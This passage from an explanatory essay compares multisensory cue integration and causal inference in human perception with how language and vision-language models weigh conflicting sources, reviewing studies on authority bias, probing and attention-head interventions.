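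An auditor who sees a model follow the text can't infer a bias from that alone. Log-odds of 1 in favour of the text could come from text evidence of 3 and image evidence of −2, each with a weight of 1. They could also come from equally strong evidence of 2 and −2, with a weight of 1.25 on text and 0.75 on images. Only the second model has an integration bias, and the auditor could tell the two apart by asking about each source alone. In both cases, the answer may be what the model's own way of combining the evidence supports, so following the text doesn't by itself make the answer dishonest.

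## When ignoring a source is the right response

A model may be right to follow one source and ignore another, because the two may describe different things. Reliability-weighted integration assumes that they describe the same thing. If you see a cat ahead of you and hear a dog behind you, averaging their positions gives a place where there is neither. Perception researchers therefore add a step called causal inference, in which the observer decides whether to combine two cues by judging whether they have the same cause.

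### The probability of a common source

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, set out the standard model for a light and a sound. The observer has a noisy reading of each position, x_V for the light and x_A for the sound, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_A. The observer also starts with two expectations. Objects tend to lie near straight ahead (0°), with a spread of σ_P, and a light and a sound come from one object with probability p. Bayes' rule then gives

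P(common source) = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂).

L₁ measures how probable the two readings are if one object produced both, and L₂ how probable they are if two unrelated objects did. With Gaussian noise,

L₁ = exp(−[(x_V − x_A)²σ_P² + x_V²σ_A² + x_A²σ_V²] / 2D) / (2π√D), where D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P²,

L₂ = exp(−x_V² / 2(σ_V² + σ_P²) − x_A² / 2(σ_A² + σ_P²)) / (2π√((σ_V² + σ_P²)(σ_A² + σ_P²))).

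The gap between the readings, x_V − x_A, appears only in L₁. If there is one object, noise must account for the whole gap, whereas two objects can be in different places.

Suppose σ_V is 2°, σ_A is 8°, σ_P is 15° and p is 0.5, and the observer sees the light at 0°. The ratio L₁/L₂ then simplifies to 2.06 × exp(−0.00563 x_A²). If the sound seems to be 5° away, the ratio is 1.79 and the probability of a common source is 1.79/2.79, or 0.64. At 30°, the ratio is 0.013 and the probability is about 0.01.

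The observer still has to say where the sound was. The best estimate would average the two cues, weighted by reliability, if they certainly shared a source, and would ignore the light if they certainly did not. An observer who is unsure can minimize the expected squared error by averaging these two estimates, weighting each by the probability of the case it assumes.

| Heard position | Probability of a common source | Fused estimate | Separate estimate | Average of the two |
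|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.64 | 0.3° | 3.9° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 0.54 | 0.6° | 7.8° | 3.9° |
| 20° | 0.18 | 1.2° | 15.6° | 13.0° |
| 30° | 0.01 | 1.7° | 23.4° | 23.1° |

The separate estimates are smaller than the heard positions because the observer expects objects to be near the centre. The light pulls the averaged estimate by 2.3° when the sound is 5° away, by 3.9° at 10° and by only 0.3° at 30°. If the cue weight were fixed, the pull would keep growing with the gap.

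Noise affects this judgment as well as the weights, because a disagreement between two precise cues is stronger evidence of different sources than the same disagreement between noisy ones. If hearing were as precise as vision here, with σ_A at 2°, a gap of 10° would give a 0.01 probability of a common source instead of 0.54.

### Evidence that people do this

Körding's group showed 19 people a brief flash, played them a brief sound, or did both at once. Each came from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right, and people pressed buttons to report where they saw the flash and heard the sound. The flash influenced the reported position of the sound less when the two were farther apart. A model that infers whether the flash and sound share a source, with four fitted parameters, explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies, compared with 56% for a model that always fuses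 them. A model that always keeps them separate also fitted worse. The fitted sensory noise was 2.1° for vision and 9.2° for hearing, and the fitted prior probability of a common source was only 0.28.

The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment. On each trial, people said whether the light and sound had one cause. When they said there were two, they placed the sound slightly further from the light than it really was. Suppose the sound is at 0° and the light is 5° to the right. When noise makes the sound seem close to the light, people tend to report one cause. On most of the remaining trials, noise shifted the perceived sound to the left, so its average reported position is left of 0°. An auditor who looks only at trials on which an AI model reported a conflict could produce the same artefact.

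People can also give different answers about the two cues. Aller and Noppeney (2019), in *To integrate or not to integrate*, asked 13 people to locate either a sound or a cloud of dots. The position of the dots almost wholly determined where people reported the dots, but it had much less influence on where they reported the sound, particularly when the two were more than 6.6° apart. An observer who always fused the cues would report the same position for both. A brain-imaging study reviewed by Kayser and Shams (2015) in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain* likewise found separate and fused estimates in different brain regions.

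A cue's shrinking influence doesn't prove that people infer causes, because they might simply discount any outlying cue. In *Decoding self-motion*, Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026) consider experiments that change a cue's likely source to be stronger evidence. For example, people judging which way they are moving rely more on visual motion that fits their own movement than on motion that an independently moving object could explain.

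### The dispute over the decision rule

Researchers disagree about what people do once they have judged how likely a common source is. For the sound at 10° in the table, that probability is 0.54. An observer who averages the two explanations' estimates, weighted by their probabilities, answers 3.9°. One who selects the more probable explanation answers 0.6°. One who uses probability matching answers 0.6° on 54% of such trials and 7.8° on the other 46%. Probability matching, like switching, gives the same mean answer as averaging.

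Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, compared the three rules using the full spread of each person's answers. Of the 110 people they could classify, 82 were best described by matching, 18 by averaging and 10 by selection. But Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, presented the same trials twice and found that practised observers repeated their answers more often than matching predicts.

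People may also use a simpler rule, combining cues whenever the gap between them is below a fixed limit, however noisy the cues are. Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, tested this with 11 people who felt themselves move on a platform while watching a moving scene. In one task they judged whether the two directions matched, and in another they judged the direction of the platform. Data from the second task alone could not rule out that several of them always fused the cues, but data from both tasks did. Sun and colleagues point out that a fixed limit explained the combined data at least as well as the full Bayesian rule.

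The standard formula also simplifies how people perceive position. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people five tasks and found that sensory noise rises away from the centre and then levels off. People's expectations had a narrower central peak and broader tails than a Gaussian. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general pattern that people combine cues less as a common source becomes less plausible than it is for any exact rule.

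### Documents, claims and remembered facts

The same question arises with text. Suppose a model remembers that a town has 40,000 residents, and a document says 52,000. The document may use a later census, include the surrounding district or describe another town with the same name. Both figures could be right, and their average, 46,000, might not match any real population. Dates, place names and the speaker's identity help a reader judge whether two statements concern the same fact, just as the distance between a light and a sound helps an observer judge whether they come from the same source.

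A source can also address the right fact and be wrong about it. Suppose a model is 90% sure of answer A to a question with four options, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the others. A source then names B. If the source is right with probability q, picks each wrong option equally often and makes errors unrelated to the model's own, the odds of B against A are

(1/27) × q / ((1 − q)/3) = q / (9(1 − q)).

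If q is 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1 against B, and the model should keep its answer. At 0.9 the odds are even, and at 0.99 they are 11 to 1 in favour of B. So the model should change its answer only if it has reason to think the source is right more than 90% of the time.

People judge claims about the world by more than the speaker's past accuracy. Psychologists call people's defences against misinformation epistemic vigilance. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) divides it into vigilance toward the source (whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning) and toward the content (whether the message fits what the listener knows). *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that a Bayesian model accounting for an adviser's motives best describes how people use advice.

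Language models often stick to a remembered fact when a passage contradicts it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), which reviews experiments on these conflicts, gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. Ignoring that statement is sensible if the user wants the true capital, but not if the user is setting up a story.

### Changing the source while the claim stays the same

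Researchers can test how a model judges sources by attributing the same claim to different sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not rely on facts learned in training. The tables in each of 7,440 pairs differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how much a model's preference between the two answers changed when they added a source to each table.

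All 13 open models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. That ordering is reasonable, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Repetition adds evidence when it comes from an independent report, but not when it is a copy of the same report.

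An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), compared evidence from a reputable source with an anonymous post, detailed evidence with general remarks, and newer evidence with older. Correct evidence raised confidence in the right answer in every model tested. How much recency should matter depends on the question. A model should usually trust a newer document over an older one about a town's population, but the documents' dates matter much less if the question is when the town was founded.

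*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied both the authority of a source and the quality of its evidence. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then received a counterclaim to its own position. The supposed source had four levels, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence also had four, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. For each model and topic, the counterclaim stayed the same across all 16 combinations.

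Models barely moved on clearly false claims. They moved further on claims that overstated a real effect or put a reasonable point too absolutely. An observer with sensible prior beliefs would do roughly the same, since a health claim with no scientific support needs far stronger evidence than a call to moderate an extreme statement. A model also has reason to doubt that the World Health Organization made such an unsupported claim because, as *Correction or Manipulation?* notes, anyone can easily attribute a claim to a source.

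Qi and Lerman's measure, Trust Elasticity, makes it hard to judge more than this. It divides the shift toward the counterclaim by the product of the authority level and the evidence level, so a two-point shift scores 2 after a Reddit user's pilot study and 0.125 after the World Health Organization's trial. A high average may therefore mean that a model shifts in response to weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the model shifts more when the evidence is strong. Qi and Lerman do report that when the evidence was weak, greater authority alone produced larger shifts. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model wrote its own counterclaims.

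### Right answers abandoned for a false label

Other experiments attach a source label to an answer that the experimenter knows is wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) keeps the question, the options and the suggested wrong answer fixed, and changes only the source said to support that answer. It counts how often a model switches from the correct answer to the suggested one, which separates deference from ordinary mistakes. By the earlier calculation, some of these switches could be reasonable. A model that was 60% sure of its answer should defer to a source it believes is right 90% of the time, even though the experimenter knows the label is false.

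*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models can switch to wrong answers even when nothing in the prompt justifies a change. The experimenters identified a direction in the models' hidden states associated with authoritative sources, then added it while the models processed prompts that mentioned no source. In four of five families of open models, this produced more switches to wrong answers than the controls did. At the strongest setting, OLMo-3.1-32B switched on 58.8% of items and GPT-OSS-20B on 32.7%. Because the intervention is artificial, these rates don't show how often a real source label has too much influence.

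A model may also misjudge a source because it doesn't check the source's evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one example, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, while the others averaged about 82%. With 2,400 customers, the interval should be about four percentage points wide, so the analyst's interval is impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it suspicious in its reasoning but still settled on 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst's figure a weight of 0.82 to 0.91 against the others' average. Across the models and three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

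When the models reviewed the retention claim alone, all six identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time, so they could have discounted the source but mostly didn't. No model caught a similar flaw in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. A model that can't recognise a flaw may be giving the source the weight that its own understanding supports.

Telling the models to verify the statistics made them rely less on valid figures as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.5, whose weight on the source fell by 0.24 when the figures were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid.

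### What an auditor has to fix or measure

The ideal answer depends on what the model was entitled to believe about its sources. In the earlier ruler example, the image indicates a position of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the sentence indicates 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose the marker in the picture is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and the sentence may describe a different picture. The auditor asks for the marker's position in the picture shown. The table gives the best answer for four prior probabilities that the sentence describes that picture.

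| Prior probability that the sentence belongs | Probability after seeing the conflict | Best answer | Weight on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.580 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.569 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.534 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.506 | 0.94 |

If the auditor assumes that the sentence and the picture belong together, a model that answers 0.506 seems to neglect the sentence. If sentences usually come from other pictures, the same answer is correct. The auditor can't call either source underused without knowing which assumption was reasonable.

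One solution is to set the belief, for example by telling the model that nine in ten sentences belong to their pictures and making that true of the trials. Another is to use interchangeable sources. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked four small models to infer a hidden rule, such as addition, from up to eight worked examples, one of which followed a different rule. No example deserved more trust than another, so the majority should have decided the answer. But the single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time. An observer who expected the rule to change partway could reasonably favour the last example, so an auditor should also tell the model that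 one rule applies throughout.

An auditor who can't control what a model believes has to measure it. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) first asks a model what it remembers, then adds contradictory passages, and compares the result with a control with the same question and number of passages but no conflict. This measures the model's confidence in its memory, but not its trust in the passages. Asking the model directly about its trust is only partly reliable. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An auditor can check a model's stated trust against its choices on invented facts, where its memory can't interfere.

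The trials should also include sources that are right. A model that never changes its answer would pass every test with false labels, but would also reject every correction. *Correction or Manipulation?* therefore compares how readily models yield when the user is right and when the user is wrong. This distinguishes models that can tell the two cases apart from models that tend to yield in both.

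## Whether a source can still be reported after it is combined

When the marker is at 0.50 on the ruler, the sentence's range is centred on 0.60, and a model answers 0.58, its answer gives neither position. The model may still have both positions and be able to report either one on request. Or it may have kept only the average, in which case it can't recover the original positions, because many pairs of values average to 0.58. Perception researchers call this loss mandatory fusion, meaning that the observer combines the cues and can then no longer use them separately. An auditor needs to know whether this has happened, because a model can't withhold a position it no longer has.

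### Picking the odd one out

Fusion can make different stimuli seem identical. Suppose a person gives sight and touch equal weight. A bar that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high then has the same average as a bar that looks and feels 55 mm high. Someone who has only the average can't tell the two bars apart, but someone who still has either cue can. Researchers call stimuli "metamers" when they differ physically but seem identical.

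Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining sensory information*, looked for metamers of this kind. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* (Hospedales and Vijayakumar, 2009) describes the design in detail. On each trial, people examined three stimuli, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one version, the stimuli were bars that people could see and feel. In the other, they were slanted surfaces, and the two cues to slant were both visual. One was the change in texture as the surface recedes, and the other was binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views.

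The researchers first measured how much a single cue had to change before people could reliably find the odd stimulus. They then changed both cues in the odd stimulus, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. The results should depend on what people compare.

| What the observer compares | Cues change in the same direction | Cues change in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
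| One cue only | As good as with that cue alone | As good as with that cue alone |
| Each cue in turn | As good as with single cues | As good as with single cues |
| The average only | Better than with either cue alone | Worse, and at chance if the changes cancel out |
| The average, then each cue | Better than with either cue alone | As good as with single cues |

The last column tests for loss of the separate cues. Anyone who still has both cues can ignore one and do as well as with the other alone, so a score below the single-cue level suggests that the separate cues are no longer available.

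In both versions, people did better when both cues changed in the same direction than when they had only one cue, so they were combining the cues. When the cues changed in opposite directions, people judging slant needed larger changes to notice them than they had needed with a single visual cue. Performance dropped much less with sight and touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that people lose single-cue information when they combine two visual cues, but not when they combine vision with touch.

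### How complete the loss is

Hospedales and Vijayakumar argue that this conclusion is too strong. If people kept only the average, they would miss opposed changes of any size. A bar that looks 75 mm high and feels 35 mm high also averages 55 mm. But people did detect large opposed changes, even between two visual cues, and performed poorly only over a limited range. The data therefore show that people fuse cues more strongly within vision than between the senses, not that they lose the separate cues completely in one case and keep them fully in the other.

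The participants' comments help explain this. In the sight-and-touch version, they sometimes noticed a difference in size, but often they chose the odd bar because they noticed that the seen and felt sizes disagreed.

Hospedales and Vijayakumar built this strategy into a model of an ideal observer. The observer compares three hypotheses, each treating a different stimulus as the odd one, and chooses the one that best explains all the readings. This change alone didn't help, because an observer who assumes that both cues always share a source still misses opposed changes of any size. The researchers then added causal inference, letting the observer consider that the odd stimulus's two cues might have separate sources. The observer can then identify the odd stimulus from the conflict alone, if the conflict is large enough.

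For two visual cues, this model predicted the thresholds with a typical error of 2.6°, compared with 3.9° for a rule that checks each cue in turn. For sight and touch, the errors were 0.8 mm and 0.9 mm, a negligible difference given that the researchers had fitted the prior probability of a common source to each person's data. The fitted probability was higher for two visual cues than for sight and touch, which is reasonable because two visual cues from the same spot nearly always come from one object, while people sometimes look at one thing and handle another.

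A large conflict can also stop people from fusing two visual cues because it is evidence that one of them rests on a false assumption. Landy and colleagues give the example of an ellipse, whose shape is a good cue to slant if it is really a circle seen at an angle. If binocular disparity indicates a very different slant, the figure is probably an oval, and the observer should ignore its shape when judging slant.

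Noticing a conflict takes less information than reporting each cue. Suppose a model has only a weighted average of 0.58, with a weight of 0.2 on the image, and the fact that the two positions are 0.10 apart. The image may show 0.50 and the sentence 0.60, or the image may show 0.66 and the sentence 0.56. Both pairs give the same average and gap, so the model could truthfully report a conflict and still be unable to name either position.

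### Adolescents judging slant

Bedford, Pellicano and colleagues (2015) ran a simpler test of fusion in *Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*. Adolescents saw two discs, one slanted at 45° and the other either at the same angle or 12.5° away from it, and judged whether the slants matched. The researchers scored them with d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when a person can't tell matching pairs from different ones and rises as the person gets better at telling them apart.

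The 14 typically developing adolescents scored 1.37 with texture alone, 1.43 with disparity alone, and 2.23 when the two cues agreed. When the cues changed in opposite directions, they scored only 0.54. For those same changes, they scored 1.37 with texture alone and 1.03 with disparity alone, so they would have done much better by closing one eye, which removes disparity and leaves texture.

These scores are close to what reliability-weighted averaging predicts. A cue's d′ is the size of the change divided by the cue's standard deviation, so for equal changes its square is proportional to the cue's reliability. For an observer who has only the weighted average, this gives

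d′ with agreeing cues = √(1.37² + 1.43²) = 1.98

d′ with conflicting cues = (1.37² − 1.03²) / √(1.37² + 1.03²) = 0.48.

The score with conflicting cues stays above zero because texture was the more reliable cue, so the two changes don't quite cancel. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages.

The study also tested 16 autistic adolescents, who scored 0.92 with conflicting cues, 1.54 with texture and 0.96 with disparity. Because 0.92 is not significantly below 0.96, Bedford and colleagues suggest that this group fused the cues only when they agreed. But full averaging predicts a score of 0.80 for this group, and the observed score, with a standard error of 0.22, is compatible with that too. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

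Fusion seems to develop with age. In an earlier experiment that Bedford and colleagues describe, six-year-olds gained nothing from two agreeing cues, but conflicting cues didn't make them worse.

### Averaging without losing the cues

People can average cues and still keep them separate. Aston, Pattie and colleagues (2022), in *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion*, taught participants an arbitrary link between the shape of an oval and its colour. For some, taller ovals were pinker and wider ones greener. Participants then adjusted the colour of one patch to match another, and their matches varied less when the shape was also available. In a second experiment, participants also changed how much they relied on shape when the uncertainty changed.

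To test for fusion, Aston and colleagues asked 34 people which of two patches matched a reference. The wrong patch differed from the reference in colour, but its shape suggested a difference in the opposite direction, so someone who could only average the two cues would find it harder to reject. The misleading shape did not make the patch harder to reject. The participants had apparently averaged the cues when it helped and could still judge colour by itself. They had trained for less than two hours, so longer experience might lead to fusion.

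Whether cues come from one sense or two doesn't reliably predict fusion either. Aston and colleagues cite an experiment which found that people fused cues from vision and the balance organs of the inner ear when judging how far their bodies had turned. Experimenters therefore have to test whether an observer has lost the separate cues, because they can't infer it from the weight of a cue, the gain in precision or the number of senses involved.

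### A combined percept or a combined judgement

Some philosophers doubt that fusion happens in perception. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (Linton, 2021) starts from the finding that people keep the separate cues when they combine sight and touch. The bar still looks as tall as vision indicates and feels as tall as touch indicates, so people don't seem to experience the combined height at all. Linton concludes that the combination is an "integrated judgement" and not an "integrated percept". On this view, people infer the height from what they see and feel, although the inference may be automatic and unconscious.

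Linton extends the argument to visual cues, arguing that the highly artificial stimuli in the odd-one-out experiment may have led people to judge cues as fused when they were not. Mandrigin argues more narrowly, in *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism*, that support for the Bayesian model of integration is not enough to show that perception itself combines sight and touch.

Mandrigin's claim seems right, because a brain that averages two cues early and one that averages them just before answering can produce the same answers. Linton's argument is less secure. The survival of the separate cues doesn't rule out a combined percept, since the brain could hold both cues and the combined percept.

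### Separate and combined estimates in the brain

Brain imaging offers some evidence that the brain holds several estimates at once. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people while they reported the location of either a burst of noise or a cloud of dots. The noise and the dots each came from one of four positions between 10° left and 10° right, chosen independently. The dots were either tightly clustered or widely scattered, to vary their reliability. With the two reporting tasks, this made 64 conditions. The results come from five people.

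The researchers fitted a causal-inference model to each person's answers. It explained 82% of the variance, compared with 79% for a model that keeps the cues separate and 61% for one that always fuses them. They used the fitted model to calculate four estimates for every condition: the position of the sound alone, the position of the dots alone, the fused position, and the final answer that causal inference predicts. Then they trained a decoder to recover each estimate from patterns of brain activity and compared its accuracy across regions.

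In the early visual and auditory areas, the decoder did best at recovering the separate estimates. In the posterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, it did best with the fused estimate, and further forward in the same groove, with the causal-inference estimate. Rohe and Noppeney interpret this as a hierarchy in which the brain first represents each cue, then the average of the cues, and finally an estimate that allows for separate sources.

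Like probing a model, decoding shows that an estimate can be recovered from a region, but not that the person's answer depends on it. The estimates are also hard to tell apart because they are often nearly equal. With the average fitted values, tightly clustered dots at 10° right and a sound at 10° left give a separate visual estimate of 9.4° and a fused estimate of 8.5°. Scattering the dots widens the difference, giving 7.6° and 4.9°. No region contained only one kind of estimate, so the hierarchy describes which kind was most prominent in each region. People also knew throughout a session which signal they had to report, so differences in attention may explain part of the pattern.

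People's answers show that they still had separate information about the sound and the dots, but their reports of where the sound came from shifted towards the dots, as in the earlier experiments with lights and sounds. This shift does not mean they had lost information about the sound, because the dots are relevant evidence about its location. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has kept a cue should therefore ask about the cue itself, such as which number the sentence contains, and not about the fact that both cues describe.

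### Asking a model for one source

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested four open models on this kind of question. They paired each image with a caption that named the wrong thing, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Then they asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question has a clear right answer that depends on only one source. They also tested each source alone to check that the models could read it.

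Accuracy fell in almost every case when the other source contradicted the one the question asked about, and most of the wrong answers named what the other source showed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision reported captions less accurately than images, and often named the object in the image instead. Qwen2.5-VL did the opposite on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it reported the caption correctly 98% of the time but the image only 35% and 31% of the time. On Pascal VOC, it did well on both, with 92% for images and 86% for captions.

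When these models made errors, they usually reported the wrong source correctly, which doesn't look like fusion. A fused answer would be a compromise that matches neither source, such as 0.58 on the ruler. However, categories such as dog and cat leave little room for compromise, so a test with numbers would be more informative.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the information from one of the sources. On Pascal VOC, linear probes recovered both the object in the image and the one in the caption with very high accuracy after the early layers, whichever source the model was asked about. Another probe detected whether the image and caption agreed, with nearly perfect accuracy by the final layers. The models therefore had information about each source and about the conflict, although this doesn't show that they used it.

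To find which source dominated the hidden states, the researchers then clustered the states without using labels and checked whether the clusters matched the objects in the images or those in the captions. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's states clustered by caption even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they clustered by whichever source the question asked about. Across models, image sets and questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the requested source dominated. This high correlation is not very surprising, because the states came from the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. When a model is about to answer "cat", its states there will naturally resemble its states for other cats.

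### Attention heads that change the report

Hua and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on attention heads, the many components in each layer of the model that move information from one position in the input to another. They took 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC, asked Qwen2.5-VL about both sources, and multiplied the output of one head at a time, at the last position of the prompt, by a number between −10 and 10.

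Some heads, which the researchers call router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked for. Others, called promotion heads, favoured the image or the caption regardless of the question. The researchers then multiplied the output of one head of each kind by 10 and tested the model on other sets of images. The table gives the percentage of correct reports on three of the five sets. CUB-Color contains pictures of birds, with questions about their colour.

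| Images and question | Unchanged model | Router head × 10 | Image head × 10 | Caption head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CUB-Color, image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| CUB-Color, caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

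Strengthening the router head raised the share of correct image reports on CIFAR-10 by 10 percentage points and barely affected the caption reports. On CIFAR-100, strengthening the image head raised correct image reports from 31.4% to 41.5%. With 100 categories, the model could hardly have named the right one so much more often unless it already had information about the image. At least some of its failures therefore happened because it didn't select the right source, not because the image information had been lost.

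The intervention didn't correct most of the CIFAR errors. The remaining errors may have the same cause as the corrected ones, since multiplying one head's output by 10 is a crude change, or the model may have had too little usable information about those images. The router head also made caption reports worse on CUB-Color, so it doesn't work as a general switch between sources.

### What it means to name a source, or fail to

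Suppose a model answers 0.58 on the ruler and then, when asked where the marker is in the picture, correctly answers 0.50. The model can read the image separately from the sentence when a question requires it, but it may have read the marker's position only after the second question.

Prompt order can make the test more informative. In most vision-language models, each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions. If the image comes first, then the sentence, then the question, the hidden states for the image can't depend on the sentence or on which source the question asks about. Rohe and Noppeney suggest a similar precaution with people, waiting until both signals have been presented before telling them which one to report.

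This order also makes complete fusion unlikely in such a model, because the sentence can't alter the hidden states for the image, and the model can use those states when it forms its answer. However, the model can still discard details of the image in its later layers, or combine the cues at the last position and fail to separate them again.

A model may fail to report what a source shows for several reasons. If it also fails when it sees that source alone, it probably can't read it. If it succeeds with the source alone but gives the other source's content when both are present, the two are competing, as they seem to in Qwen2.5-VL. If it answers 0.58 when asked only about the picture, and gives the same answer for other pairs of positions with the same weighted average, it is behaving like the people who couldn't separate texture from disparity. Even then, its hidden states may still encode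 the picture's position, so a failed report is weaker evidence that the position was lost than a successful report is that it was kept.

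## Evidence found inside models but missing from their answers

When a model fails to report what a source shows, researchers can look for the missing evidence in its hidden states. Several studies have found it there, and they often conclude that models see well but fail to act on what they see. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the researchers showed about the evidence. From weakest to strongest, they can show that it is:

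- decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden states
- decodable beyond the wording of the question, meaning that the probe does better than a classifier that reads only the text
- causally active, meaning that changing the states that carry it changes the output
- sufficient to correct the answer, meaning that wrong answers become right when the model makes more use of what it already has

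Many studies reach the third level, but usually by testing answers that were already correct. The few experiments on wrong answers have corrected only a minority of them.

### False details in film clips

Nguyen and colleagues built their test from 500 film clips, each between one and five minutes long. Each clip had two questions about what could be seen and two about what could be heard. In each pair, one question was accurate and the other contained a false detail. The model could choose one of four ordinary answers or reject the question because a visual or an audio detail was wrong.

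The seven open models that accepted most of the false visual details did even worse with sounds, rejecting at most 6.6% of the false audio details. Four of them rejected none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model, rejected 94% of the false visual details and 49% of the false audio ones, but it answered only about half of the accurate questions correctly, partly because it rejected too many of them. The eighth open model, Qwen3-Omni, behaved similarly to Gemini.

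A multiple-choice format might discourage models from rejecting a question, so Nguyen and colleagues also asked directly whether the visual description was accurate. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over true and false descriptions. The last column shows how well probes made the same distinction after the researchers removed whatever the question's wording could predict. Guessing would score 50% in both columns.

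| Model | False visual details rejected | Accuracy when asked directly | Probe accuracy, wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 7% | 54% | 79% |
| OmniVinci | 7% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16% | 51% | 78% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 9% | 50% | 79% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 9% | 53% | 77% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 16% | 54% | 81% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 14% | 52% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73% | 61% | 80% |

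Most of the models did little better than guessing when asked directly, so the claim that they detected the false details depends on evidence from their hidden states.

The probe accuracy of up to 86% mentioned earlier came from an easier test with twice as many accurate questions as false ones, so always answering "accurate" would have scored 67%. The probes in the table were tested on equal numbers of each, but wording may still give away the false questions, because a language model wrote the false details. The probes, excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5, scored about 3 to 7 percentage points above the text-only classifier's 73%.

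This margin is a cautious estimate. The researchers removed only what one model of sentence meaning could capture, so some clues from individual words may remain. If they had removed every trace of the wording, any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the film. For sounds, the probes scored 65% to 70%, below the 71% that a classifier achieved from the words alone, so the evidence that models detected false sounds is weaker.

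The near-perfect score for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is probably an artefact. The probe reached it at the model's second layer, before the model could have done much to compare the question with the clip. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the score to raw signals from the model's visual and audio components, but the clip was the same for accurate and false questions, so those signals alone couldn't distinguish them. It seems more likely that the probe detected an unnoticed difference in how the model received the two kinds of question.

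### Feeding the probe's signal back

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the signal could improve the answers. They trained new probes to estimate the probability that a question contained a false detail. The higher the estimate, the more they raised the model's scores for the two rejection options.

The models' average accuracy across accurate and false questions rose 15 points, from 38% to 53%. They correctly rejected more false questions (from about 11% to 54%) but correctly answered fewer accurate ones (from about 65% to 52%). When the researchers limited that drop to at most 3 points, the average gain was still 9.9 points.

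The signal was clearly useful, but it may have come largely from the wording. In seven of the eight models, the new probes were 70% to 72% accurate, about the same as the text-only classifiers, though the comparison is rough because the test conditions differed slightly. The exception was again Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose new probe was 97% accurate but produced the smallest gain, 6.7 points. A probe that had really detected the conflict so well should have helped more. A good control would be to feed a text-only classifier's estimates back in the same way and measure how much of the gain remains.

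The researchers also built the connection between the signal and the answer themselves. The improvement therefore shows that the information would help a model that acted on it, but not that the existing model's later layers could have used it.

### When the probe does the work

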